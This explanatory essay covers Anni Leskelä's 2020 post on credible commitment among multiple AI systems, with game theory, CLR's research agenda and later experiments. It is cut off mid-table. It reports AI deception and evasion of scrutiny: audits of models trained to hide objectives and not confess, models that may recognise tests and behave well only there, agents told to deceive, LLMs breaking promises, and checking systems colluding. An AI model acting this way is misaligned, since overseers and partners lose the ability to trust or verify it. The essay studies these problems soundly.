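# Anni Leskelä on commitment and credibility among multiple AI systems

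## The 2020 post, its definitions and CLR's research agenda

A credible commitment is a promise or a threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out. People make their commitments credible with contracts, deposits, reputations and courts. In her long 2020 post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä asked whether advanced AI systems could do something comparable with each other. Leskelä was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, and she published the post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.

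Leskelä writes about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilization about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The post assumes a multipolar scenario, a future in which several AI systems hold power, none can dominate the rest, and no outside authority can enforce law on all of them. Such systems resemble states more than citizens, because they can make agreements but nobody else will enforce them. The post is about commitments from one AI system to another. Leskelä mentions in a footnote that commitments from AI systems to humans would also be interesting, but doesn't discuss them further.

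The post was public by 8 December 2020, when the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, which lists it among ten entries of public research for the year. CLR's own site carries a slightly different text under another title, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. The argument is the same in both, but in the CLR text Leskelä warns more plainly that commitments also make threats more workable, and so could "cause significant value loss for almost any goal system". On LessWrong, Leskelä says only that commitments can make threats more efficient.

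### Why commitment matters

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Jesse Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, CLR's research agenda on conflict among AI systems, gives the game the following payoffs, with driver A's first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
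| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose that B drives on with probability *q*. Swerving then earns A an average of −*q*, and driving on earns (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.1. So if both drivers drive on one time in ten, neither can do better by changing alone, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium. They crash in 1% of games and each expects −0.1. (There are two other equilibria, in which one driver always swerves and the other never does, but nothing in the payoffs tells the drivers who is to be which.)

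Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window. B can now only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10, so B swerves and A gets 1. A has gained by giving up the option to swerve. This works only if B sees it in time, and if B has just done the same, they are certain to crash. Commitment races carry this danger because each party gains by binding itself before the others do.

B can have reason to swerve without being sure that the wheel is gone. At these payoffs, B does better to swerve whenever the chance of A driving on exceeds 10%. This threshold falls as the crash gets worse, so at very high stakes a commitment can influence others even if they don't fully believe it. With a crash payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, the threshold is 0.1%.

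In Chicken, a driver can win at the other's expense by committing, but the problem in war is usually that nobody can commit, which leaves everyone worse off. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may fight for any of three reasons: they cannot credibly commit to a settlement, they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton gives indivisibility little weight, citing an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d*. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to that country. A lottery that awards it the territory with probability *p* is worth *pd*, and the rival also avoids losing *c*. However, the loser of the lottery must then hand over the territory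 without a fight, so both sides still need to be able to commit to accepting the result.

The problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, nearly all of it in future years, and a war would cost each side 10. One state would win today with probability 0.7, but next year with probability only 0.3. War now is worth 60 to it (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to its rival, so both would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35. Next year, however, war will be worth 60 to the rival, which can then reopen the deal and refuse anything under 60, leaving the weakening state with 40 at most. The rival would promise today not to do this, but it has no way to bind itself. So the weakening state attacks now, and both do worse than under the split, even though neither is bluffing or misinformed and the territory can be divided.

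Leskelä starts from this picture of international relations and asks whether it must also hold for AI systems. Without enforceable agreements, they too would spend resources on arms races and monitoring, even in years without a war, and would miss trades that need trust. Systems that could bind themselves much better than states can might avoid these losses, and a system with good values might reach a stable peace with one whose values are worse. Leskelä reports the standard view that nations find it hard to avoid conflict indefinitely primarily because they lack commitment mechanisms. Clifton lists private information as a cause alongside commitment problems. This seems the safer reading, because a better way of keeping promises doesn't help a state that fights after misjudging its enemy's strength. Being able to inspect its enemy might help, and Leskelä's unusual definition of commitment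 partly covers that.

### What Leskelä means by commitment

Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to make others' model of its future behaviour match its own model of itself, or its real intentions. The model can be arbitrarily complicated, and can include probabilities or the agent's responses to what others do. The definition allows an agent to be wrong about itself, as long as the errors are too small to affect the bargaining much.

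Two other terms are closer to ordinary usage. A commitment mechanism is a way to visibly bind oneself more strongly to a future action, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the car. An approach to commitment is a broader framework that agents can use to judge and raise their own or others' commitment ability. Most of the post surveys such approaches.

The definition of commitment ability does not require an agent to bind itself to anything. Leskelä knows that this departs from the usual meaning, but defends it as a better way to capture the general transparency that matters in bargaining.

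Leskelä's definition of commitment ability leaves out an agent's power to bind itself. A driver in Chicken might have a mind that everyone can read but no binding commitments, so that at the last moment it will do whatever is then best for it. Others predict it perfectly, so by the definition its commitment ability could hardly be higher. But an opponent who has thrown out their steering wheel can see that this driver will swerve, and so wins. Readability would not help the rising state in the war example either, because its rival would see that it expects to make larger demands next year, and would attack. Readability does make commitment easier, since everyone can see when an agent has rewritten itself so that it can no longer swerve, but the agent must first be able to make that change.

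A driver who secretly removes the steering wheel can no longer swerve, but the opponent doesn't know this. The definition correctly implies that the driver has failed to make a useful commitment. The opponent still drives straight one time in ten, so the driver's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as with the wheel in place. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and the opponent's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.9.

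In a footnote, Leskelä gives a harder case, in which an agent describes itself with complete honesty but leaves out something it knows about the world, or about a process that it started earlier and that now runs without it. For example, an AI system might sincerely promise never to attack a rival, and prove its sincerity, after launching a separate program that will attack on its own. The promise is worthless even though the rival's model of the agent is accurate. Leskelä concedes that this goes against the spirit of commitment, but considers a ban on all hidden context impossibly strict, because any two agents differ in countless small beliefs and nobody can tell in advance which differences will matter. This seems fair, but it means that commitment ability in Leskelä's sense is never enough for trust by itself, and that anyone checking a promise also has to look at the agent's history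 and surroundings.

For judging the approaches, Leskelä names three properties and warns that no candidate in the post obviously has them:

- *General programmability.* Agents should be able to make a wide range of commitments and contracts. Many commitments in ordinary life work only because of some local circumstance. Leskelä's example is lending an expensive camera to a sibling, which is safer than lending it to a stranger because siblings will keep meeting. (A commenter on LessWrong objected that a sibling is simply more trustworthy. On either account the credibility belongs to that one relationship and does not carry over to strangers.)
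- *Low dependence on specific architectures.* An approach should not need AI systems of one particular design, or should at least fit the designs that people can foresee.
- *Economical viability.* The cost should compare well with what the agents could otherwise do with the same resources.

Removing the steering wheel takes few resources and works for any kind of driver, but its programmability is very poor because it can't express a conditional commitment such as "I will swerve if you do". Human contract law can express nearly any commitment using a tolerable amount of resources, but it needs a court, and by definition no court in a multipolar scenario has power over everybody.

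### The place of the post in CLR's agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came to this subject through its concern with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In an overview of CLR's research on multi-agent systems, Clifton writes that some of the largest s-risks involve agents that cause suffering deliberately, and that conflict could give them a reason to do so. For example, one system might threaten what another cares about and then carry out the threat. Clifton does not expect intelligence alone to prevent such conflict. The possible causes Clifton lists include an inability to commit to a negotiated agreement and commitments that turn out to be incompatible. A greater ability to commit would remove the first cause but could easily make the second more common.

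Section 3 of the research agenda, which Clifton published in January 2020, covers the technical side of credibility. Clifton uses "credibility" to mean whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. A single threat between rational agents usually isn't credible. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer change the target's choice, so the target expects the threatener to back down and refuses. Threats become credible if the threatener has a record of carrying them out, has visibly removed the option of backing down, or has made backing down harmful to itself. People also punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, and Clifton allows that AI systems might do the same if they are under human direction or picked up humanlike habits in training.

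Clifton then asks how AI could make it harder to be credible, given that AI systems lack evolved signals such as visible anger, and how far an agent's credibility depends on whether others can interpret it. Leskelä takes up both questions and another of the agenda's topics, program equilibrium, which is a stable outcome among programs that can read one another. Leskelä's post is broader than Clifton's technical section, which is mostly about agents with access to each other's source code. Leskelä treats that access as one approach among several and asks what would remain if AI systems turned out to be as opaque as brains.

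The post covers less of Section 2.2 of the agenda, which is about strategy. Clifton observes that transparency can either discourage or encourage dangerous commitments. A closely watched country will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, which makes dangerous simultaneous commitments less likely, but a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the opponent can't see it happen. Clifton also asks which features of greater credibility are beneficial, and how much worse things might go if anyone could commit to anything. Enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, but the law generally doesn't let people arrange to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat. Leskelä leaves most of this to later work and tentatively suggests only that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats.

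### After 2020

The later work was to cover the consequences of credible commitments, whether minds built from separate modules could compete with other designs, and how cooperation survives when only some agents can communicate credibly. Leskelä's author page at the Center on Long-Term Risk lists only the 2020 post. In its review of 2022, the center names Leskelä as a member of Clifton's research group and says that the group had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with its intended audience, so some of the promised work may exist as internal documents.

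Colleagues published on related questions. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) assumes extreme transparency and credible commitment in order to find an upper limit on the cooperation they could make possible. The paper describes these abilities as out of reach for the systems of its day. It makes progress on the consequences of commitment, but not on its feasibility, which was Leskelä's main question.

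CLR has since changed direction. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The next month, in *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) moved most of the research to experiments with large language models, though they still treated conflict as a major risk factor. Cook (2025) reports in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that by December CLR had an empirical agenda on how undesirable personas emerge in language models and a conceptual one on safe Pareto improvements. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. For instance, two AI systems might make the same demands as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if talks break down, much as in Powell's lottery.

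Proposals of this kind presuppose that agents can make commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, starts from AI systems that might be able to commit credibly, for example by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. It defines commitment broadly, to include changing one's own values or decision theory. Leskelä's question is among its open problems. The formal results behind the agenda assume that each agent can verify precisely how the others' commitments would have responded if its own commitments had been different, and DiGiovanni wants to find out whether some of the proposals could work without such precise verification.

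The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still lists the post on its *Research* page, where it describes the 2020 agenda as influential on its current priorities, especially safe Pareto improvements. Few people are working on these improvements, and in its *Summer Update 2026* CLR attributes slow progress to "very limited capacity". It has, however, begun testing whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out such improvements later.

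## Whether AI systems could read each other's intentions

The oldest proposal for making commitments between AI systems credible is for the systems to show each other their source code. Leskelä writes that people in early AI safety discussions often assumed advanced AI would rest on a general theory of intelligence. Such systems might have an elegant design that other systems could easily read, so each could check the other's code or let a trusted third party do so. Game theorists have worked out in some detail what this would make possible.

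### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

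Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 0, although both would rather cooperate and get 2. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player gains by breaking the promise.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz changed what the players choose. Each player now submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then picks an action. Tennenholtz proposed, as Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*, that both players submit the same program: cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise defect. (A program can indeed test for its own text. *Program equilibrium*, a later article on Tennenholtz's idea, describes one that Howard wrote in BASIC in 1988, which prints "Same Program" when its input is identical to itself.)

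If both players submit this program, each program finds a copy of itself and cooperates, so both players get 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program no longer finds a copy of itself and defects, so A gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The same is true for B, so neither player gains by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium. Each program amounts to the promise "I will cooperate if you do". Mutual defection is also stable, since A can't get more than 0 against a program that always defects.

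Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. If one player adds a blank line, or writes the same rule in another programming language, both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied more tolerant programs. One of them, a strict program, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit the strict program, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

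The strict program cooperates with a copy of itself, provided that both can search through long enough proofs. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will. It follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. "These two programs cooperate" meets this condition, because their code makes them cooperate once they find a proof that they will.

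The same logic can also prevent cooperation. Two copies of a lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the lenient program also loses to the strict one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the strict program produces the lenient one, so by symmetry the two must take opposite actions when they meet. Since no program can exploit the strict program, it must defect while the lenient one cooperates. Two agents can therefore know everything about each other's procedures and still fail to cooperate, even if the designer of one of them meant it to be generous.

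Leskelä also mentions a stronger form of alliance, Wei Dai's idea of merged utility functions. A utility function is a formula that scores every possible outcome. If two systems each had one, they could both adopt a weighted sum of the two as their new goal. Neither would then have a separate interest that could give it a reason to break an agreement. But their goals would have to exist in this compact form, and each would need to check that the other had made the change.

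### Why learned systems may be hard to read

Leskelä doubts that transformative AI will be this easy to read. In 2020 progress came mostly from training larger systems in more complex environments, and less from understanding the building blocks of intelligence. Such a system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and its ordinary source code reveals little about what it will do. This problem remains unsolved, and Duclaux and colleagues list moving from their toy programs to large neural networks as a main task for future work.

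AI systems may also differ from each other more than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, which helps them judge one another's sincerity. Leskelä, crediting Richard Ngo, suggests that humans could even be better at being credible and honest than AI systems with separate origins. This argument is weaker if the systems are closely related or if, like today's language models, they learn from much the same human writing.

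Leskelä distinguishes between understanding how an agent makes decisions and verifying what it will do in a specific bargain. Even a good explanation of how an agent decides may not be enough for a bargaining partner. For example, someone may know that a bank's model relies mainly on income and past debts, but not whether it will approve a particular loan. Verification looks least plausible when one agent is much more capable than the other or has a reason to mislead it.

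Designers could try to build systems that are easier to understand from the start, for instance by using fewer parameters, but this usually limits what a system can do. Cynthia Rudin has argued that the loss may be small, because many different models often fit a dataset about equally well and some of them are probably understandable. Leskelä thinks this argument may not extend well to general intelligence, especially if the systems are competing and need to use computing power efficiently.

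Leskelä is also sceptical that a mind built from separate modules might be easier to inspect piece by piece, since an agent could use trustworthy modules in underhanded ways. A module for planning deliveries, for example, may do exactly what it appears to do, but the rest of the system determines whether it is used to deliver medicine or weapons. Human brains are probably quite modular, but this hasn't made people's intentions easy to read.

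More hopefully, AI systems may eventually understand intelligence better than human researchers do and redesign themselves to be readable. They would have a reason to if others offered better terms to partners they could check. Leskelä therefore predicts that early systems would be poor at making commitments despite their superhuman abilities in other areas, and that their successors would be much better at it. The prediction depends on readable designs being competitive, which is uncertain. Even a readable design would not close the loophole of the separately launched attack program, because an agent could launch one before redesigning itself.

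### Rehearsals and genuine copies

Some readers on LessWrong were more optimistic. One suggested that agents could exchange code and simulate each other without understanding the code. Each agent would test whether its copy of the other betrayed its partner when given the chance. This avoids having to interpret the code, but an agent that recognises the simulation might behave well there and still betray its partner in reality. Current language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

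Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses. They prove that if the players don't randomise, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent that knows which situations are tests can make such a replacement by changing only what it does outside them, so tests can deter betrayal only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

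Reading doesn't have to be complete, though. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program received only probabilities for which of eight known programs it was facing. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence that they were facing a suitable partner, all equilibria at a transparency of 0.47 were mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds mean little for real AI systems, which won't be choosing from a list of eight programs, but they show that partial information can be enough. (The researchers see a danger in this, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same information to collude.)

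Another commenter thought that an advanced AI might well inspect another's finished network and verify its commitment, because hiding intentions in a network may be harder than finding them. The other agent could still modify itself or build a successor after the inspection, so the commenter suggested that it could publicly bind itself to using the inspected network, for instance through a blockchain. This would address later changes to the network, but not anything the agent had already set up elsewhere.

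The inspected network might also not be the real one. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that AGIs (AI systems with humanlike general abilities) could let others inspect copies of them. A reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. The reply acknowledged that work on program games doesn't really address this, and that AGIs might find ways to solve the problem or to deceive each other. An agent could give access to the machine it is communicating from, but that machine might hold a modified copy while a more powerful original ran elsewhere. A trusted host could vouch for the copy, but the agents would then depend on a third party.

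Even a genuine program may not determine what its owner does. Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer, and each program's output automatically becomes its player's move. Outside the game, a program could output "cooperate" while its owner disconnected it and attacked. The shared computer provides some of the enforcement that courts provide for human contracts, and rival AI systems would need a substitute for it.

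### Language models that read each other's programs

Until recently, research on program games was almost entirely theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% of the time with all names in the code replaced by random strings. So it was mostly following the logic of the programs. Newer models may well do better, but nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader, as a rival might.

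In a second experiment, agents running on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

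The deceptive agents wrote misleading programs but didn't do substantially better than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage, and the agents then relied more on the record of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which types would spread in a population. Honest agents didn't always win in these simulations, even with full access to their opponents' code. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both an honest and a deceptive population could be stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both the honest and the deceptive ones.

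These experiments show that language models can read short commitments written as code, but not that they can read each other, because the network that writes each program stays hidden. An opaque AI system could perhaps make simple promises through a readable program, but the experiments guaranteed that each program was genuine and that its output was binding.

### Searching networks for hidden objectives

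Audits of language models come closer to inspecting a mind. Researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and investigators who don't know the aim try to find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), with 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess.

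The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text that the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting methods. On the hardest type of model to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

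Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival is hiding a hostile plan, and that an inspection would detect such a plan 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a hidden plan falls only to about 9.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls to about 16%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because every model in AuditBench had something to hide, so the test can't measure how often an investigator would accuse an innocent one. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use evidence its tools had uncovered. A more capable AI might do much better with the same tools, although its rival might also be better at hiding.

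Searching a model's internals can work very well when investigators know where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that its method ranked the feature for a planted objective first in all six paired runs. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand. But the researchers compared text that showed the objective with text that didn't, and a suspicious rival may have no such examples. Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find because the extra training that creates them is so narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help in these audits would help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

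Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether investigators could predict a model's decisions, which is closer to verifying a commitment. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten pieces of information. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for examining the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the best kind of tool improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

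An AI system with a complete copy of its rival wouldn't be limited to ten decisions, since it could run the copy on as many cases as its computing power allowed. For ordinary decisions, this may make simulation more useful than studying the network's internals. Studying the internals matters most when the copy might recognise that it is being simulated. In that case, the system can't rely on the rival's own explanations either.

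## Arbitrators, trust networks, delegates and reputation

AI systems that can't read each other well enough to trust a promise could ask a third party to judge it. Leskelä suggests that they might build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents it serves. It would examine an agent that wants to make a promise and report whether the agent means it, but it would not punish broken promises. Agents that disagree about what the laws should be might accept such a system more readily than a central power that enforces laws, since they would only have to agree that voluntary promises are worth having.

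### Building an arbitrator

People at AI companies or safety organisations could build the arbitrator in advance, or AI systems could build it together once they are in use. Leskelä also imagines that a single, unusually trusted agent might take on the job for the security and resources it would bring.

Joint construction is meant to prevent bias. If several agents of similar ability build the arbitrator and watch each other do it, none of them can easily rig it in secret. This works better against one cheat than against a group, because two of three builders may share an interest in verdicts against the third. The builders also can't interpret the finished arbitrator, which is by design far more complex than they are, so they would have to check what went into it, such as the training data and the code. That is easier, but a flaw that none of them recognised would remain.

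Leskelä doubts that even a large advantage in ability would be enough. Nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, while humans have billions, yet researchers had spent years trying to emulate it without much success. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* questioned the example. The commenter thought researchers can't run the worm's neural network because they know which neurons connect to which, but not how strong the connections are. An arbitrator with a complete copy of an AI system could run it.

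The commenter is right that this weakens the analogy. But people who audit language models have all the connection weights and still often fail to find hidden aims, so missing data can't be the only difficulty. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would also have to judge agents by their origins, their history and small inconsistencies in their behaviour. This would give it at least some chance of noticing an attack program that an agent launched before making its promise.

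The arbitrator would need a lot of resources, and it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of self-improving agents. The agents would fund it only if the deals it made possible were worth more than the resources it used. Leskelä offers the reassurance that if the remaining gains ever became too small to justify an arbitrator, this could be because the agents had already made their most valuable commitments and settled into a fairly cooperative state. However, the gains may be too small from the start. If an arbitrator used 10 units of resources a year and made possible deals worth 8, the agents wouldn't build it and would lose the 8 every year. It is also unclear whether they could switch it off after a successful period, because they could then modify themselves without anyone checking.

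Another comment asks whether an arbitrator would be a singleton, meaning a single power that dominates the world. For roughly this reason, Leskelä sets aside central powers that punish other agents, since a world with one is no longer really multipolar. An arbitrator that only verifies promises is different in theory, but an agent it declared untrustworthy might find no trading partners, which would effectively be a punishment. The other agents would also be giving more and more resources to a system much more capable than themselves, and the world would stay multipolar only as long as they were right to trust that it has no goals of its own.

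### Trust through intermediaries

Agents may save resources by relying on existing trust instead of building a central arbitrator. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B trust each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because they have a history together. A and C have neither, but they can verify an agreement through B. Larger groups could form longer chains, or agents could sell each other their services as evaluators.

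B may want something in return. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a way of dividing the gains from cooperation among players who can cooperate only along certain links. Suppose A and C can make a deal worth 1, and B contributes only the connection. Each player's share is the value it adds when it joins the players who arrived before it, averaged over the six possible orders of arrival.

With only the links A–B and B–C, the deal becomes possible only when the last player arrives. Each player is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. If A and C also have a direct link, the deal becomes possible once both have arrived. B adds nothing and gets 0, while A and C get 1/2 each.

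So B has a reason to help A and C, but also to stop them from learning to trust each other directly. Competition would weaken B's position. If a fourth agent, D, also has links to both A and C, then B's arrival matters only when A and C have already arrived and D hasn't. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders of arrival, so B and D get 1/12 each and A and C get 5/12 each. B might also vouch for C too readily, because it earns its share only if the deal goes ahead.

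Leskelä suggests that trust is largely transitive, which would make long chains practical. But a chain becomes less reliable with each added link. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of five holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and a chain of ten with probability about 35%. A second, separate chain would provide a check on the first, but a weaker one if agents in both chains share the same blind spots.

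Trust may also fail to carry over from B to A because C may treat B well on account of their shared history. Even if B honestly reports that C has always kept its promises, A then learns little about how C will treat A. B could address this by promising to compensate A if C cheats. A would then only need to trust B, but B would need enough resources to cover the loss, which probably rules out the largest stakes.

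Leskelä calls the approach a rough sketch and says its connection to plausible scenarios is shaky. Which agents can trust each other at first depends mostly on which agents exist and how they came about, although cooperating developers could deliberately create some of these trust links.

### Delegates with different incentives

An agent can sometimes make a commitment believable by handing the decision to someone who wants to keep the commitment. Suppose a company earns 10 a year as the only seller in its market. If a rival enters, the company can share the market and earn 4, or start a price war in which it earns 1 and the rival loses money. The owner would rather share, so the rival enters. But if the owner hands the decision to a manager whose only job is to protect the company's place in the market, regardless of profit, the manager would fight. The rival therefore stays out, and the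 company keeps earning 10.

Economists call this strategic delegation. Leskelä traces the formal theory to John Vickers (1985) and the manager example to Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987). Delegation works only if the rival believes that the manager's incentives are real and will not change. But once the rival has entered, the owner would gain 3 if the manager gave way, and could offer the manager part of that gain to do so.

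Leskelä takes her main objection from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who pointed out that giving delegates their new incentives must itself be credible. An AI delegate as complex as the system that sent it may be no easier to understand. The sender could instead train a delegate for one negotiation only and let the other side watch the training. But someone must then carry out the agreement. This presumably takes a more generally capable agent, and the other side still can't be sure of that agent's intentions.

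The parties can also change their own incentives without sending a delegate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that players sign over shares of their future rewards to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, suppose each player keeps 70% of its own payoff and receives 30% of the other's. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0.2 and defecting earns 0. So cooperation is better whatever the other player does, and the same holds whenever both players keep less than 75%.

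The players still have to bind themselves to the transfer. Willis and colleagues don't specify how, but they mention legal contracts, programs that read each other's code, and smart contracts, which are code, often on a blockchain, that carries out agreed terms automatically. A payment is easier to automate than a promise not to attack, which is an advantage for systems without a court. But transfers need a currency that all players value equally, and a player that destroys its rival may never have to pay.

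### Reputation when stakes rise

Suppose an agent's partners trade with it until it breaks a promise, and then never again. Being trusted is worth *v* to the agent each round. The agent weights each round *d* times as much as the one before, either because it cares less about the future or because the relationship may end. The future value of being trusted is then *v*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *vd*/(1 − *d*). The agent keeps a promise as long as the one-time gain from breaking it is no greater than this.

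With *d* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the limit is 9. The agent will keep every promise it could gain 5 by breaking, then break one when it could gain 20. An agent with *d* = 0.99 has a limit of 99 and would keep that promise too, but until then the two have identical records. Leskelä makes this point without the formula, writing that when stakes grow over time, most agents prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they will do later. High stakes can also lower the limit. In a struggle that may end with one side wiping out the others, the agents can't count on many more rounds, so *d* is lower, and at *d* = 0.5 the limit is only 1.

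One reader replied that this weakness may correct itself. If honesty over small stakes is poor evidence of honesty over large ones, fewer agents will be honest just for the sake of their reputation. Honesty then becomes better evidence, until the two effects balance. Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy and have clean records. If every untrustworthy agent imitates them, the chance that an agent with a clean record is trustworthy stays at 50%. If only a fifth of the untrustworthy agents do, that chance rises to 83%.

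But this correction depends on agents having something to lose by being honest on a small scale. If the trade that honesty brings already makes it worthwhile, as in the formula, untrustworthy agents have no reason to stop imitating trustworthy ones, and a clean record remains uninformative.

A more practical suggestion in the comments is that agents could use early dealings to steer towards a world where they settle important matters through many small interactions. An agent with a limit of 9 can't credibly promise to resist a gain of 20 from cheating, but it can credibly promise to honour a deal split into four instalments if cheating on each would gain it only 5. But some things are hard to divide this way, such as a chance to destroy a rival in a single attack.

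Reputation also requires that others can recognise an agent and will punish betrayal. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents may lack stable reputations because people can create and shut them down at will. As for punishment, *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) describes a small trial in which three people each traded with two language-model agents. In round 10 the agents withheld everything they had promised, as programmed. The people kept trading, and so did language models in the same position. If betrayal has so little consequence, the future value of being trusted is much lower than the formula suggests.

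### Experiments with promises and contracts

Players who interact only once have no reputation to lose. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play six one-shot games in groups of three to five players. The prompt gave each model its own public announcement of what it would do and those of the other players, then asked what it would actually do. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

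Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when their gain would harm the group. Most models' written reasoning showed little sign that they noticed they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the promises. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own as well. But a model that chooses its own promises might make only those it means to keep.

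*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. Six models were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under repetition, a model kept the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, it met new partners and saw their records. Under mediation, the players proposed and voted on mediators whose plans were public, and the winning mediator chose the moves of everyone who delegated to it. Under contracts, they proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did.

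The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
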